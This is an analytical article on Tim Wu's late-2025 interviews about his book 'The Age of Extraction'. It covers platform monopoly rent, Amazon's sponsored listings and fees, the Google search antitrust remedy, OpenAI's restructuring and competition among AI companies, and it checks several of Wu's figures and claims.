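# Tim Wu's 2025 interviews on "The Age of Extraction" and artificial intelligence

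## Tim Wu, the book and the interviews of late 2025

Tim Wu is a law professor at Columbia University who writes about private economic power. He worked in Silicon Valley and took his first academic post at the University of Virginia. He coined the term "net neutrality" in 2002 for the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, according to *ITLP Presents* (2025), UCLA DataX's notice of a talk he gave in Los Angeles. He was President Joe Biden's special assistant for technology and competition policy from 2021 to 2023. Columbia Law School's *The Age of Extraction With Tim Wu* describes him as an architect of Biden's antitrust policies.

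Knopf published Wu's *The Age of Extraction* in November 2025, and between late October and the end of December he discussed it in more than a dozen podcasts, broadcasts and stage events. Wu argues that a few technology platforms, including Amazon, Google and Facebook, offered a great deal for very little in their early years, then used their position to take ever more money, data and attention from the people who had come to depend on them. He thinks an economy that runs on such platforms and on artificial intelligence could enrich everyone, but could also squeeze whole industries and divide the country into two classes. The second half of the book is about what he calls an "architecture of equality", a set of structural changes meant to make the economy work for more people.

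Wu regards the book as the last of a trilogy, according to Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication that interviewed him in November. *The Master Switch* (2010) is about the rise and fall of information empires. *The Attention Merchants* (2016) describes how companies learned over the twentieth century to gather attention and resell it to advertisers. Jennifer Szalai grouped the three books in the same way in The New York Times Book Review, in a passage the publisher reprints on its page for *The Age of Extraction*. She also mentioned *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), Wu's short book on corporate power, and judged that reality had caught up with his warnings.

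Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked Wu why he had written the new book, and he answered that he had lived through the story. In Turner Lee and Wu's *The Age of Extraction* (2025), an episode of the Brookings podcast TechTank, he recalled the 1990s belief that the internet would make everyone rich, bring democracy to every country and give every creative person an audience. He thinks people of his generation trusted the founders of companies like Google and Amazon too much, as though their motives were hardly commercial. Some of his most idealistic friends went to work for Google or Facebook, and he now suspects they should have been starting nonprofit versions instead. They also assumed that the platforms would stay open because the web they were built on was open.

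Wu gave a more personal account on stage in Toronto to Vass Bednar, who co-hosts a podcast for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. In the published conversation, CIGI's *Convenience Costs*, he describes going back to old issues of Wired magazine and books of the period to find out what had gone wrong. Some reviewers had called his book pessimistic. Wu replied that he wrote it out of optimism, because he still thought the dream of the 1990s was a good one and wanted to recover it. He also said his time in Silicon Valley had been a mixed experience, as many of the people he worked with there were later convicted of felonies.

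### Platforms and antitrust

An ordinary business makes something, sells something or performs a service. Wu gave Turner Lee the examples of a shoemaker, a shoe store and a hair salon. A platform is a business that hosts dealings between other people, such as the stock market or the marketplace a city provides for its traders. Ancient Greek cities had a large central square where people bought, sold and made speeches, so the category is old and covers more than commerce. It includes social networks as well as Amazon's marketplace.

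Platforms gain power as more people gather on them. On Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2025), a podcast that the journalist Bethany McLean and the economist Luigi Zingales host, Wu explained this with the example of the Tokyo fish market. Once all the fish sellers go to one place, the buyers follow, and then every seller has to be there. A rival market might charge traders less, but it would open with no fish and no customers. Wu argued that strong forces push towards a small number of platforms, but not that every platform must become a monopoly. He said that specialised markets survive, and gave Etsy, the online marketplace for crafts, as an example.

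Zingales then contrasted the Roman Forum, a public place managed by the city, with the places where people now meet to trade, or even to find a partner, which companies run for profit. Wu agreed and thought this difference set the present apart from other periods. The history matters to his case because it makes public provision the norm and the profit-seeking platform the exception. The stock exchange fits that history less well than the city square does, since brokers founded the London and New York exchanges as private associations. Wu's description of platforms to Turner Lee as having been "more or less a public function" leaves some room for such exceptions.

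US antitrust law forbids companies to monopolize a market and blocks mergers that would reduce competition. Wu said on *Capitalisn't* that it "disables the defenses against market discipline", meaning that enforcers stop a dominant company from buying its challengers or otherwise shielding itself from them.

### The interviews

The interviews began before the book was out, with *Why the Real Road to Serfdom Runs Through Silicon Valley*, an episode of Andrew Keen's podcast Keen On America. On 3 November Wu appeared on CNBC's morning programme Squawk Box, and the network also released the interview in Squawk Pod's *Big Tech's Big Challenges & Transportation Sec. Sean Duffy* (2025). The same day he spoke on his own campus at Columbia Law School's *LPE Book Talk* (2025), moderated by his colleague Lev Menand. Blue Owl Group's *Tim Wu* (2025), a podcast with Colin Crowell, followed on 4 November.

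In Toronto, Wu mentioned that he had been on stage in New York "yesterday" with Lina Khan. Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, while Wu worked in the White House. The event listings match his account. Potluck Asian America's *Author Talk* (2025) lists the New York Public Library event with Khan for the evening of 6 November, and the programme for Hot Docs' *Curious Minds Festival* (2025) lists the Toronto conversation for 7 p.m. the next day.

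He then went to California. On 10 November he appeared on the San Francisco public radio station KQED, in a programme titled *Click. Scroll. Surrender. Tim Wu Warns Against The Rise of Big Data*, and spoke at Commonwealth Club World Affairs' *Tim Wu* (2025). On 12 November he was in Los Angeles, where he talked with Julia Powles at UCLA in the afternoon. That evening he talked with Mohammad Tajsar, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, at Library Foundation of Los Angeles' *The Age of Extraction* (2025). The debate organiser Intelligence Squared hosted him on 18 November and published the video as *Former White House Advisor Tim Wu on How Tech Platforms Threaten Our Future*. WSJ's *Biden's Antitrust Architect on How Big Tech Threatens U.S. Prosperity* (2025), an episode of the newspaper's podcast Bold Names, followed on 21 November.

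Release dates can mislead about when Wu said something. The library released the Khan conversation on 21 January 2026, as Library Talks' *Tim Wu with Lina Khan* (2026). CIGI's *Policy Prompt* released the Toronto event on 17 March 2026, more than four months after it took place. Intelligence Squared waited six weeks before releasing the first part of its podcast version, *How Tech Platforms Threaten Our Future* (2025), on 31 December. The gap is shorter for *Capitalisn't* but matters more, because the conversation turned to current events. Zingales says they are taping a few days after OpenAI won permission to become a for-profit company. OpenAI completed that change on 28 October, which puts the taping around the start of November. The episode appeared on 20 November, and Chicago Booth posted its transcript on 2 December.

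The table gives the date of the event if there was an audience or a live broadcast, and the release date otherwise. The dates for Keen On America, Lawfare, *Capitalisn't*, Slate Money and Techtonic come from podcast directories. Where there is no transcript, the theme is based on the organiser's description.

| Date in 2025 | Programme | Host | Format | Main theme | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
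| 22 October (release) | Keen On America | Andrew Keen | Podcast | Concentrated private power | Video; summary with quotations |
| 3 November | CNBC Squawk Box, on Squawk Pod | Programme's presenters | Television | Competition at home as the answer to China | Audio; summary |
| 6 November | New York Public Library, on Library Talks | Lina Khan | Stage | Wealth extraction and class division | Audio |
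| 7 November | Hot Docs, Toronto | Vass Bednar | Stage | Convenience and the lost hopes of the 1990s | Audio; full transcript |
| 10 November | KQED Forum | KQED presenter | Radio | Taking power back from technology companies | Audio; summary |
| 10 November | Commonwealth Club World Affairs, San Francisco | Laura Sydell | Stage | Rebalancing the economy | Video; summary |
| 12 November (release) | Lawfare Daily | Kate Klonick and Alan Rozenshtein | Podcast | How platforms changed over 15 years | Audio; transcript |
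| 18 November | Intelligence Squared | Alex Krasodomski | Stage | Monopoly in the AI economy | Video and audio; summary |
| 20 November (release) | *Capitalisn't* | Bethany McLean and Luigi Zingales | Podcast | How government could limit platform power | Audio; full transcript |
| 21 November (release) | WSJ Bold Names | Christopher Mims and Tim Higgins | Podcast | Monopoly as a threat to US competitiveness | Audio and video; summary |
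| 24 November (release) | Brookings TechTank, with Turner Lee | Nicol Turner Lee | Podcast | What platforms are and how they gained power | Audio; full transcript |
| 9 December (release) | Slate Money | Elizabeth Spiers | Podcast | Faded optimism and antitrust enforcement | Audio; summary |
| 29 December | WFMU Techtonic | Mark Hurst | Radio | The book in general | Audio |

### The quality of the record

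Wu's words are easiest to check in the full transcripts of *Capitalisn't*, TechTank and the Toronto event. Lawfare also offers a transcript, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Lawfare Daily* (2025), and Columbia Magazine, published by his university, printed a question-and-answer interview, Cox's *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'* (2025). All of these texts are unpolished. In the TechTank transcript, Wu asks what would happen "if we rer the clock on electricity", presumably "reran", and sellers are "filling" their margins shrink where he must have said "feeling". The Toronto transcript has inaudible gaps and misspells Lina Khan's first name. A figure or name that appears in only one of these transcripts needs a second source.

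Wu also repeated himself. In all three full transcripts, he compared the platforms with electric utilities and asked why the public tolerates behavior from platforms that it would never accept from a utility. The transcripts are therefore a fair guide to his standard case, and audiences elsewhere probably heard much the same. They are a poorer guide to what individual hosts contributed. Khan, for example, told Wu in New York about deception in Amazon's advertising auctions, but the Toronto transcript contains only his retelling of her account the next day.

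Hosts' and producers' summaries are even weaker evidence. CNBC's description of the 3 November programme wrongly identifies Wu as an adviser "under President Trump"; he worked for Biden. Andrew Keen wrote that Silicon Valley is turning people into "digital serfs" and attributed the warning to Wu. None of the five quotations Keen published from the interview contains the phrase, although Wu did tell McLean that the country seemed "headed for feudalism". Intelligence Squared reported that Wu argued that breaking up the technology monopolies is "ultimately the only solution". On *Capitalisn't*, taped a couple of weeks earlier, he had said he was increasingly open to utility-style regulation of platforms, perhaps even with a cap on Amazon's fees. He may have spoken more bluntly to a live audience, or the organiser may have overstated his view.

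Many of Wu's interviewers were already sympathetic to his views. Turner Lee introduced herself as a fan, and Khan had endorsed the book before she interviewed him about it. Zingales did press him, but in favour of stronger intervention, asking why he had not pushed harder for utility regulation when he was in government. In Toronto, Bednar put the opposing case in one question, imagining a financier who called Amazon's conduct "just really smart business". CNBC and The Wall Street Journal address investors and executives, so a reader looking for a more sceptical interviewer might start with those two recordings.

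## What Wu meant by extraction

In Toronto, Wu defined extraction as taking wealth or other assets worth far more than the service people get in return. He called it a technical term and said economists know it as "extraction of monopoly rent", according to the transcript in CIGI's *Convenience Costs*. Monopoly rent is the part of a price that a business can charge only because its customers have no good alternative.

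Suppose a covered market costs $10 per trader per day to run, including a normal return for its owner. If several such markets competed for traders, the daily fee would settle near $10. But suppose only one market has customers. A trader makes $60 a day there before paying the fee and could make $20 selling by the roadside, so the owner can charge up to $40 before the trader leaves. If the owner charges $36, the trader keeps $24, which is still $4 more than at the roadside, and $26 of the fee is monopoly rent. If the market cost $36 per trader per day to run, the same fee would contain no monopoly rent, so a high price is not in itself extraction.

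Wu's definition also leaves the word "worth" ambiguous. In the example, a place in the market is worth up to $40 a day to the trader, more than the $36 fee, so by that measure the fee is not excessive. The definition works only if "worth" means what the service would cost under competition. Wu used that standard when he told Cox, for Columbia Magazine, that extraction means getting more out of people than they would pay in a competitive market.

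Wu gave Cox the example of someone who does not want to pay ten dollars for bottled water but pays anyway. He called this "a kind of coercive taking", different from both robbery at gunpoint and paying a fair market price. But feeling coerced is an unreliable test of extraction. Speaking in Toronto, Wu also cited the rent on modest apartments in that city and in New York, and said both places had little supply and a lot of demand. Those conditions can raise rents even when thousands of landlords compete, and tenants will feel just as coerced.

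### Amazon Marketplace

Wu's main example is Amazon Marketplace. Amazon began as a bookseller and later opened its site to anyone with something to sell. Wu credits the company with a real innovation in handling shipping for these sellers. Around 2012, by his account, it kept only 15 to 20 percent of their revenue, and people left their jobs to sell there. He mentions a barber in Indiana who had success with a hair pomade.

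The low fees brought in sellers, who brought in buyers, and soon neither group could easily go elsewhere. Wu said Amazon then started turning "the extraction dial" and its fees went up. He called the sponsored result Amazon's "master stroke". Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Age of Extraction*, an article for the advertising trade site PPC Land, that Wu described the same two stages to Lawfare, first building a better product and then extracting from the people who use it.

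Sellers bid against one another for these listings, which appear at the top of a search. Suppose ten sellers offer near-identical phone stands and each makes $8 on a sale before advertising. Few shoppers look past the first results, so the top place is worth almost $8 a sale to each seller. A seller who offers $3 loses it to one who offers $4, and the bidding can continue until little of the $8 is left. This is what Wu means when he says sellers "bid away their own margins". If they competed by cutting prices instead, shoppers would get the money that now goes to Amazon.

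Wu also argues that the listings make search worse for shoppers, and some evidence supports this. Rijo reports that in 2023 the University College London researchers Tim O'Reilly, Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato found that an ad typically lifted a product 17 places above its position in Amazon's own ranking. They concluded that the ads were mostly an extra fee on merchants.

In Toronto, Wu went further and repeated Khan's charge that Amazon misled sellers about the auctions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states made a similar accusation in court on 31 August 2026, alleging that Amazon told advertisers it ran second-price auctions, in which the winner pays one cent more than the next-highest bid. A seller who bid $2 against a rival's $1.20 would expect to pay $1.21, and so could safely bid close to the full value of the ad slot. According to the complaint, Amazon began adding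 a hidden surcharge in 2019, and by 2024 advertisers using its Sponsored Products listings paid their full bid about 80 percent of the time. *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, puts the surcharges at over $20 billion.

Amazon replied that the FTC had cherry-picked its findings and that the average price of a click had stayed flat after inflation, according to WNYC's *The U.S. sues Amazon again*. If the government proves its case, it will have shown that deception cost sellers money, in addition to what they lost by bidding against one another. Deception is a separate wrong from monopoly rent, since even a company with many competitors can mislead its customers.

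### Wu's figures for Amazon

Wu told Turner Lee that sponsored results earned Amazon $56 billion in 2024. He put the figure at $57 billion in Toronto and on *Capitalisn't*, whose transcript appears in Chicago Booth Review's *Are Big Tech’s Regulators ‘Cowards’?* (2025). Amazon's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, reports $56.2 billion for 2024, but that total covers all advertising, including display and video as well as sponsored listings. On Amazon's *AMZN Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, managers described sponsored products as the largest portion of advertising revenue without giving an amount, and mentioned a first full year of advertising on Prime Video. Wu's figures for sponsored results are therefore too high, though probably not wildly so.

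The programme notes for *Capitalisn't*, in the version ECGI published as *Are Big Tech’s Regulators Cowards?*, give a much lower figure of $37 billion a year. That may be an old number, since Amazon's total advertising revenue was $37.7 billion in 2022, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Advertising Services Sales*. It could also be a typing error for $57 billion.

Wu compared the revenue from sponsored results with that of the world's newspapers in two different ways. In Toronto he said the sponsored results earned more than double the *advertising* revenue of all the world's newspapers. On *Capitalisn't* he said they earned more than double "all of the newspapers in the world combined", which a listener would take to include subscriptions and copy sales. The Toronto claim is true only if worldwide newspaper advertising revenue was below about $28 billion in 2024. The *Capitalisn't*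 claim is much stronger, because newspapers' total revenue would have to be below that amount. Wu gave no source for either claim, so neither should be repeated as fact.

Wu's remark in Toronto that the ads have "no cost" and are "pure profit" is wrong if he meant it literally. Amazon has hundreds of advertising sales staff, according to the FTC, and it also has to run the auctions and the site where the ads appear. It does not publish its advertising profit, but its accounts allow a rough check. The two divisions that contain its stores and its advertising made a combined operating profit of $28.8 billion in 2024. If all $56.2 billion of advertising revenue had been profit, the rest of those divisions would have lost more than $27 billion. That is possible, because Amazon could be using advertising money to pay for cheap delivery and low prices. But shoppers would then get some of that money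 back, and Wu's phrase on *Capitalisn't*, "valueless extraction", would be too strong.

Wu also said he thought sponsored results were Amazon's most lucrative business. Amazon Web Services, its cloud-computing division, made an operating profit of $39.8 billion in 2024. Advertising would have needed a profit margin of about 71% to exceed that.

His claim about Amazon's take is closer to the evidence. He said in Toronto that it was "creeping over 50, 60" percent, and according to a review in Washington Monthly, the book says that fees averaged more than 50 percent of sellers' revenue by 2023. Rijo quotes slightly lower estimates from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a research group that campaigns against monopoly. It calculated that Amazon kept $19 of every $100 in sales in 2014, $34 in 2021 and $45 in the first half of 2023. The 2014 estimate fits Wu's account of the early years, and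 the rise is steep even if the take had not reached half by 2023. More recent accounts suggest the same trend. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon's revenue from commissions, delivery and other services to sellers grew by 23 percent, while its advertising revenue grew by 46 percent.

However, Amazon's take includes charges for storage and delivery, which cost Amazon money and which sellers would otherwise have to buy elsewhere or do themselves, so not all of it is monopoly rent. Some of the increase may reflect sellers handing more of that work to Amazon. Calculating the monopoly rent would require knowing what the same services would cost if Amazon had serious competitors, and Wu did not offer an estimate.

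### Smart business

The financier Vass Bednar imagined in Toronto, who admired Amazon's "really smart business", would also point out that sellers are not rebelling and conclude that they accept the terms. Textbook economics would predict that unhappy sellers leave.

Wu replied that business has changed. An older and slightly naive model was to build a better product and sell it. The model he sees now, including at the business school where he teaches, is to find where a company has power over people and take as much as possible. He thinks ethics used to restrain companies. He does not find it crazy that business people pursue the new model, but he is shocked that a democracy allows it.

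This explains why Wu objects to the conduct but not why sellers put up with it, and he remarked that he had not answered her question. He gave Turner Lee a better answer, that everyone is "caught on both sides". The trader in the covered market stays at $36 a day because the roadside is worse, so staying there is little evidence that the fee is fair. The FTC and 17 states also alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices on other sites, as ClassAction.org reports in *FTC, 17 States Allege Amazon Has Used ‘Monopoly Power’ to Squash Competition*. If that is true, Amazon has made the alternatives worse as well as benefited from their weakness. The case had not gone to trial as of September 2026.

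### Attention, data and the rest of the economy

Turner Lee asked whether social media companies extract in the same way as Amazon. Wu said the basic exercise of power is the same but the commodity differs. Amazon mostly takes fees from sellers, whereas social networks take data and attention and resell the attention to advertisers. "Sometimes it's called money. Sometimes it's called data," he said, and the question in either case is whether the exchange is fair. In Toronto he compared these businesses to a casino, where customers can do what they like as long as they stay.

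Monopoly rent is harder to show where users pay no money, because there is no price to compare with a competitive one. Wu instead compares each platform with its own past. In Columbia News' *Can Economic Growth and Egalitarianism Become Balanced?* (2026), he recalled that Facebook at first protected its users' privacy and that Google had almost no ads. After the two companies became monopolies, he said, Facebook broke most of its privacy promises and filled the site with advertising. The comparison is suggestive, but young companies often offer unsustainably generous terms in order to grow, so the platforms' early terms may not have lasted however much competition they faced.

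Wu also applies the idea well beyond technology. The clearest case is a rare-disease drug with only one manufacturer, which can charge desperate patients almost anything. Wu, who worked on nursing homes at the White House, says that investors bought homes once run rather like charities and now try to "empty the account" before a resident dies. He told Turner Lee that landlords learned about ten years ago to coordinate rent increases, using software and large companies that buy up rental property. Coordination lets many landlords behave like one, which could produce monopoly rent where a shortage alone would not.

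He gave no figures for any of these industries in the interviews. Kainoa Lowman, who reviewed the book for Washington Monthly, suggested that it needed more case studies to persuade readers that they live in an "age of extraction".

### Convenience and couch lock

Sellers stay on Amazon because the buyers are there, and Wu thinks the buyers stay mainly for convenience. He said in Toronto that by about 2015 the big platforms had won their markets and needed only to keep them. He said they made a cynical but successful bet on "human laziness". He joked that Freud believed sex and death were the strongest forces in the universe, but that convenience seemed just as powerful among Wu's own friends.

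Small obstacles are enough to keep people on a platform. Wu told Cox that people can leave Amazon, but that having to type in a credit card number or create a new account makes "a huge difference". If a lamp costs $2 less on another site and a shopper would pay $3 to avoid filling in the forms, the shopper stays. Across millions of shoppers, that reluctance lets Amazon charge sellers more without losing its customers. Wu calls the resulting state "couch lock", in which users are too comfortable to leave or to care what the platform takes from them. He expects companies to use emotional attachment to AI companions to keep users in the same way.

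Wu accepts that convenience is a benefit. He told Turner Lee that "we get some in return", and he told Cox that the model is not fully coercive. This makes it difficult to say how much of Amazon's hold on shoppers comes from good service and how much from obstacles to leaving. Amazon's sales don't show whether a shopper stays because delivery is fast or because cancelling is a nuisance.

Turner Lee asked what was new, since people could once have said the same of IBM or of Microsoft under Bill Gates. Wu largely agreed. He said there is "nothing truly new under the sun" and that Silicon Valley, which grew up fighting centralized companies like IBM and AT&T, has become the problem it set out to solve. Today's companies rely more on platforms and are "much more sophisticated at preventing people from leaving", but they have the same aim as the older ones. This seems to conflict with his statement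 to Bednar that business has changed profoundly over the last 10 to 15 years. He could reconcile the two by arguing that a few monopolists always behaved this way and that many ordinary businesses now copy them, but he offered only his impressions as evidence that the practice has spread.

### From extraction to autocracy

Wu's largest claim is that extraction endangers democracy. The book calls this "the real road to serfdom", after Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, and Andrew Keen used the phrase in the title of his Keen On America interview with Wu. Wu told Keen that much of the economy has become "a resource for extraction by economically powerful actors". He said technology billionaires want to be treated "like kings of small countries", with immunity from ordinary laws. He warned that if society cannot find a way to redistribute economic power, history will, and that the most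 effective means have been world wars and major revolutions.

He set out the steps most fully in Toronto:

1. Extraction moves wealth to a small group and pushes a country towards two classes.
2. People come to feel that the system is unfair, and a mass resentment builds up.
3. When they also stop trusting their government, they turn to a strongman who says that the elites have cheated them and that he will fix it.

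Wu supported the claim about wealth with the Amazon example, which shows a company taking a growing share of its sellers' revenue, but he did not show how much this adds to inequality across a country. He told Turner Lee that America is moving towards "very extreme wealth" for some and a lower-middle-class life for everyone else, but gave no data on incomes or wealth.

Wu said that resentment can come out as hatred of immigrants, antisemitism or anger at elites, but comes from a sense of unfairness. That may be right, but he gave no reason to prefer it to the simpler view that people who say they are angry about immigration really are.

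Wu offered the most support for the claim about strongmen, but only through examples from Viktor Orbán's Hungary, Turkey, the United States, and the 1920s and 1930s. In Boardroom's *Tim Wu on ‘The Age of Extraction’*, he added that Mussolini began as a socialist who opposed the power of private companies. These cases suggest that authoritarian leaders can benefit from economic grievances, but they do not show that platforms caused the grievances, and Mussolini came to power long before technology platforms existed.

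Wu's own account of the 2024 election is also more complicated than the argument. When Luigi Zingales passed on a friend's view that Lina Khan's antitrust campaign had won Trump the election, Wu answered that the result was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. He named inflation and immigration policy, but not extraction. He also told Turner Lee that the American economy was even more unfair about 120 years ago, in the time of Standard Oil and US Steel. He said the country responded with breakups, regulation and eventually a minimum wage, without a revolution.

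## What he said about AI companies

Wu sees AI companies as possible rivals to the platforms. On TechTank, Turner Lee asked him whether selling to a bigger company isn't every startup's dream, and whether AI will inevitably concentrate the industry further. He answered that American technology has "a history of challenge". Apple took on IBM, and the Bell telephone company took on Western Union, the telegraph monopoly. AI could do the same to today's platforms and "force 'em to be better". His main worry is that the challengers will "get bought off" by the platforms first, and that AI will become one more source of couch lock, the comfort that stops users from leaving.

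He did not take up her point about startups, though it helps explain why such buyouts happen. Suppose a search company earns $10 billion a year without a serious rival. If an AI challenger appears and survives, competition will leave each company earning $3 billion a year. The challenger is worth $3 billion a year to its investors, but its survival costs the search company $7 billion a year. Both sides gain from a sale at any price between those two values. Users lose the better service or lower prices that competition would have brought, and they have no say in the deal.

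Wu simplified his historical examples. Bell sued Western Union over telephone patents, and they settled in 1879. Western Union left the telephone business in return for a share of Bell's rental income, and Bell stayed out of telegraphy. Bell's successor, AT&T, became one of the longest-lived monopolies in American history. IBM lost control of the personal computer market mostly to Microsoft and the makers of cheap compatible machines, and much less to Apple. These cases support Wu's view that challengers matter, but they also suggest that a challenger can become the next monopolist even if no one buys it.

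### Google, Gemini and AI search

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in online search, largely by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. Wu discussed the case on *Capitalisn't*, in a transcript published by Chicago Booth Review. He thought the case's most important effect might be to protect a possible AI-based successor to Google search from being "dominated, controlled, or leveraged by Gemini", Google's own AI model. He compared Google to Kronos, the Greek god who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. By his account, Google saw at least ten years ago that AI could threaten search, and began buying companies such as the British laboratory DeepMind and hiring most of the scientists it could.

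Google did buy DeepMind in 2014, but the lab was then best known for programs that taught themselves to play video games. In 2017, Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built on it. If Google had meant to absorb its potential successors, it would have had reason to keep that design private.

Mehta announced his remedy in September 2025. The government had asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he refused. His main orders were these:

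- Google may not sign exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app.
- Google may not make a phone maker carry those products as a condition of getting its app store.
- Google must give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how people use its search engine.
- Google may still pay for default placement, but under a further order in December 2025 those agreements can last only one year.

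Google appealed in January 2026, and the government filed its own appeal the following month.

Wu's main question was whether the case would stop Google from forcing Gemini on everyone "as a condition of being with Google". Mehta's order stops Google from doing this to phone makers, who can now take the app store without Gemini. But it leaves Google free to build Gemini into its own search page and browser, where Gemini can reach a huge audience without anyone's agreement. Wu was also sceptical about the shared data, because Google has a strong interest in making it useless to rivals. He wanted remedies to be "self-executing", so they would not depend on a hostile company's cooperation.

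AI also gave Mehta a reason for restraint. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, and that its makers were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. Wu saw the same companies as challengers that needed protection. The argument for restraint has lasted. *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a second judge, who found Google an illegal monopolist in advertising technology, did not break up the company either.

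Bethany McLean suggested on *Capitalisn't* that the search case had already succeeded in one way. She said Apple had chosen ChatGPT over Gemini because "we're now in a world without payments from Google". The dates don't support this, because Apple announced its ChatGPT deal in June 2024, two months before Mehta ruled against Google and more than a year before he chose a remedy. The remedy also still allows payments. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would underpin the next version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple may simply have preferred Gemini, so this doesn't show that Google forced it on Apple, but Apple's choice of supplier no longer counts in favour of the remedy.

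### OpenAI and the limits of structure

McLean asked Wu whether removing the pressure from shareholders would fix the platforms. Wu said it "would do a lot" and argued that over time "structure beats good intentions". In his view, Google's founders had good intentions but put them in a letter to investors when the company went public. They promised not to run a normal company, then set up a normal Delaware corporation, and investors gradually wore them down. He contrasted Google with Wikipedia. Its co-founder, Jimmy Wales, chose a nonprofit, and people ridiculed him for passing up a fortune.

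Luigi Zingales replied that OpenAI had the right structure and changed it anyway. He called this the "ultimate evidence" that structure doesn't matter when enough money is at stake, and he thought it obscene that the authorities had allowed it. Wu conceded that "maybe you need good intentions and structure". McLean added that somebody has to hold a company to the structure it originally chose.

Zingales oversimplified OpenAI's restructuring when he described it as a change from a nonprofit to a for-profit corporation. OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit subsidiary since 2019, and the nonprofit parent still controls that business, which today's company took over. The restructuring changed who could profit and by how much.

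| | Before | From 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The business | A for-profit company that capped investors' returns | OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap |
| Control | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Profits above the caps | About 26 percent of the shares, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
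| Microsoft's financial claim | A capped share of profits | About 27 percent of the shares |

A public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the plan go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions, including that the nonprofit's safety committee keep the power to halt a model's release.

The nonprofit therefore kept formal control but gave up its claim to the largest possible profits. This partly supports Zingales, since the cap was the limit that would have cost investors the most if OpenAI became enormously valuable. McLean's point fits the facts best, because the two attorneys general could have objected. Wikipedia is also an easier case than Wu implied, because it runs on donations and volunteers and never had to raise billions of dollars for computers.

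### Was Wu fighting yesterday's war?

On 25 October 2025 Andrew Keen discussed Wu's book on his show Keen On America with Keith Teare, who publishes the technology newsletter That Was The Week. According to the episode's notes, Teare thought Wu and the antitrust regulators were "fighting yesterday's war". He thought the real contest was now in AI, where he called Google a "laggard" behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that challengers can emerge without heavy government intervention because the internet's basic protocols will carry anyone's traffic, and that such intervention might only kill innovation.

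A year later, Teare seems to have been right about the challengers but wrong about Google. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the strongest public models, and no platform has bought either company. Google's Gemini models are also among the strongest, so the old monopolist is one of the leaders in the new market.

Wu told Zingales and McLean that without antitrust scrutiny somebody would try to buy OpenAI, and that Microsoft had come close to buying or otherwise nullifying it. A large stake can create some of the same problems as a purchase. Microsoft held shares in OpenAI, and by early 2025 Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. In November 2025, in a deal that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing services.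 In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

These ties give the platforms a share of their challengers' success and give the challengers a reason to avoid a fight with their suppliers, but they fall short of the buyout Wu feared. Anthropic uses all three of the largest cloud companies, so none of them can easily dictate terms by threatening to cut it off. The two sides are hard to separate even in Teare's own evidence. He called Google a laggard, but in the same conversation he praised it for winning a multibillion-dollar commitment from Anthropic to use its AI chips. Neutral internet protocols help a challenger reach users but don't supply the chips it needs.

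OpenAI may instead follow Bell and become a platform itself. In *19 October 2025*, an issue of his technology newsletter, Evans (2025) described OpenAI's attempt to move into everything from data centres to advertising and apps, and its plan to make its own AI chips with Broadcom. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. These are much more limited than Amazon's sponsored results, but Wu's account of extraction also begins with a popular service that carries very little advertising.

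Teare complains that regulators are slow, and Baer and Wheeler agree in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. But that could be a reason to act earlier, which is the opposite of Teare's conclusion. The survival of OpenAI and Anthropic also doesn't show whether antitrust was unnecessary or whether the threat of it had already deterred a buyer.

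### AI spending and China

Wu argued on CNBC that competition at home was a better answer to China than reliance on the big platforms, whose defenders often say the United States needs them to compete. On The Wall Street Journal's Bold Names podcast, he said he feared that unchecked monopoly power would leave Silicon Valley "inefficient, bloated, and bested by foreign competitors". Judging by the Journal's chapter list, AI was a small part of that conversation, with the segment on the future of AI and Big Tech taking up 78 seconds of about half an hour.

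In print, Wu made a different argument: the US could outspend China on AI and still fall behind in other fields. In *Can AI Success Cost the U.S. Its Edge?*, Wu (2026) wrote that major US technology companies had spent more than $350 billion on AI infrastructure in a year, compared with an estimated $100 billion of total investment in China. In a Financial Times piece with the same figures, he added that the Chinese state and its major companies were spending more to dominate other fields, such as electric vehicles and robotics.

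The two arguments are in tension, because a bloated monopolist should be reluctant to invest, yet these companies are outspending everyone else. Wu could reply that monopoly profits let a handful of executives make the same enormous bet, leaving less money and talent for other industries. The bet was still growing when he wrote, and he cited projections of over $400 billion in spending for 2026.

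By the new year, interviewers too were asking about AI spending. In Reuters' *Is Big Tech too big to slow down?*, released on 14 January 2026, Carmel Crimmins talked to Wu about whether the companies' AI "obsession" was bad for the US economy.

### Work, companions and training data

In Toronto, Wu polled his audience on whether AI would improve things. Vass Bednar estimated that about a third were optimistic and two-thirds wary. Wu said he "couldn't see anything" from the stage, but that the split was typical. He said a New York audience had been gloomier, with perhaps one optimist, who looked to him like a computer programmer. People who come to hear a critic of technology companies are not a fair sample of the public. Wu used the poll mainly to ask why people had been so much more excited about the internet.

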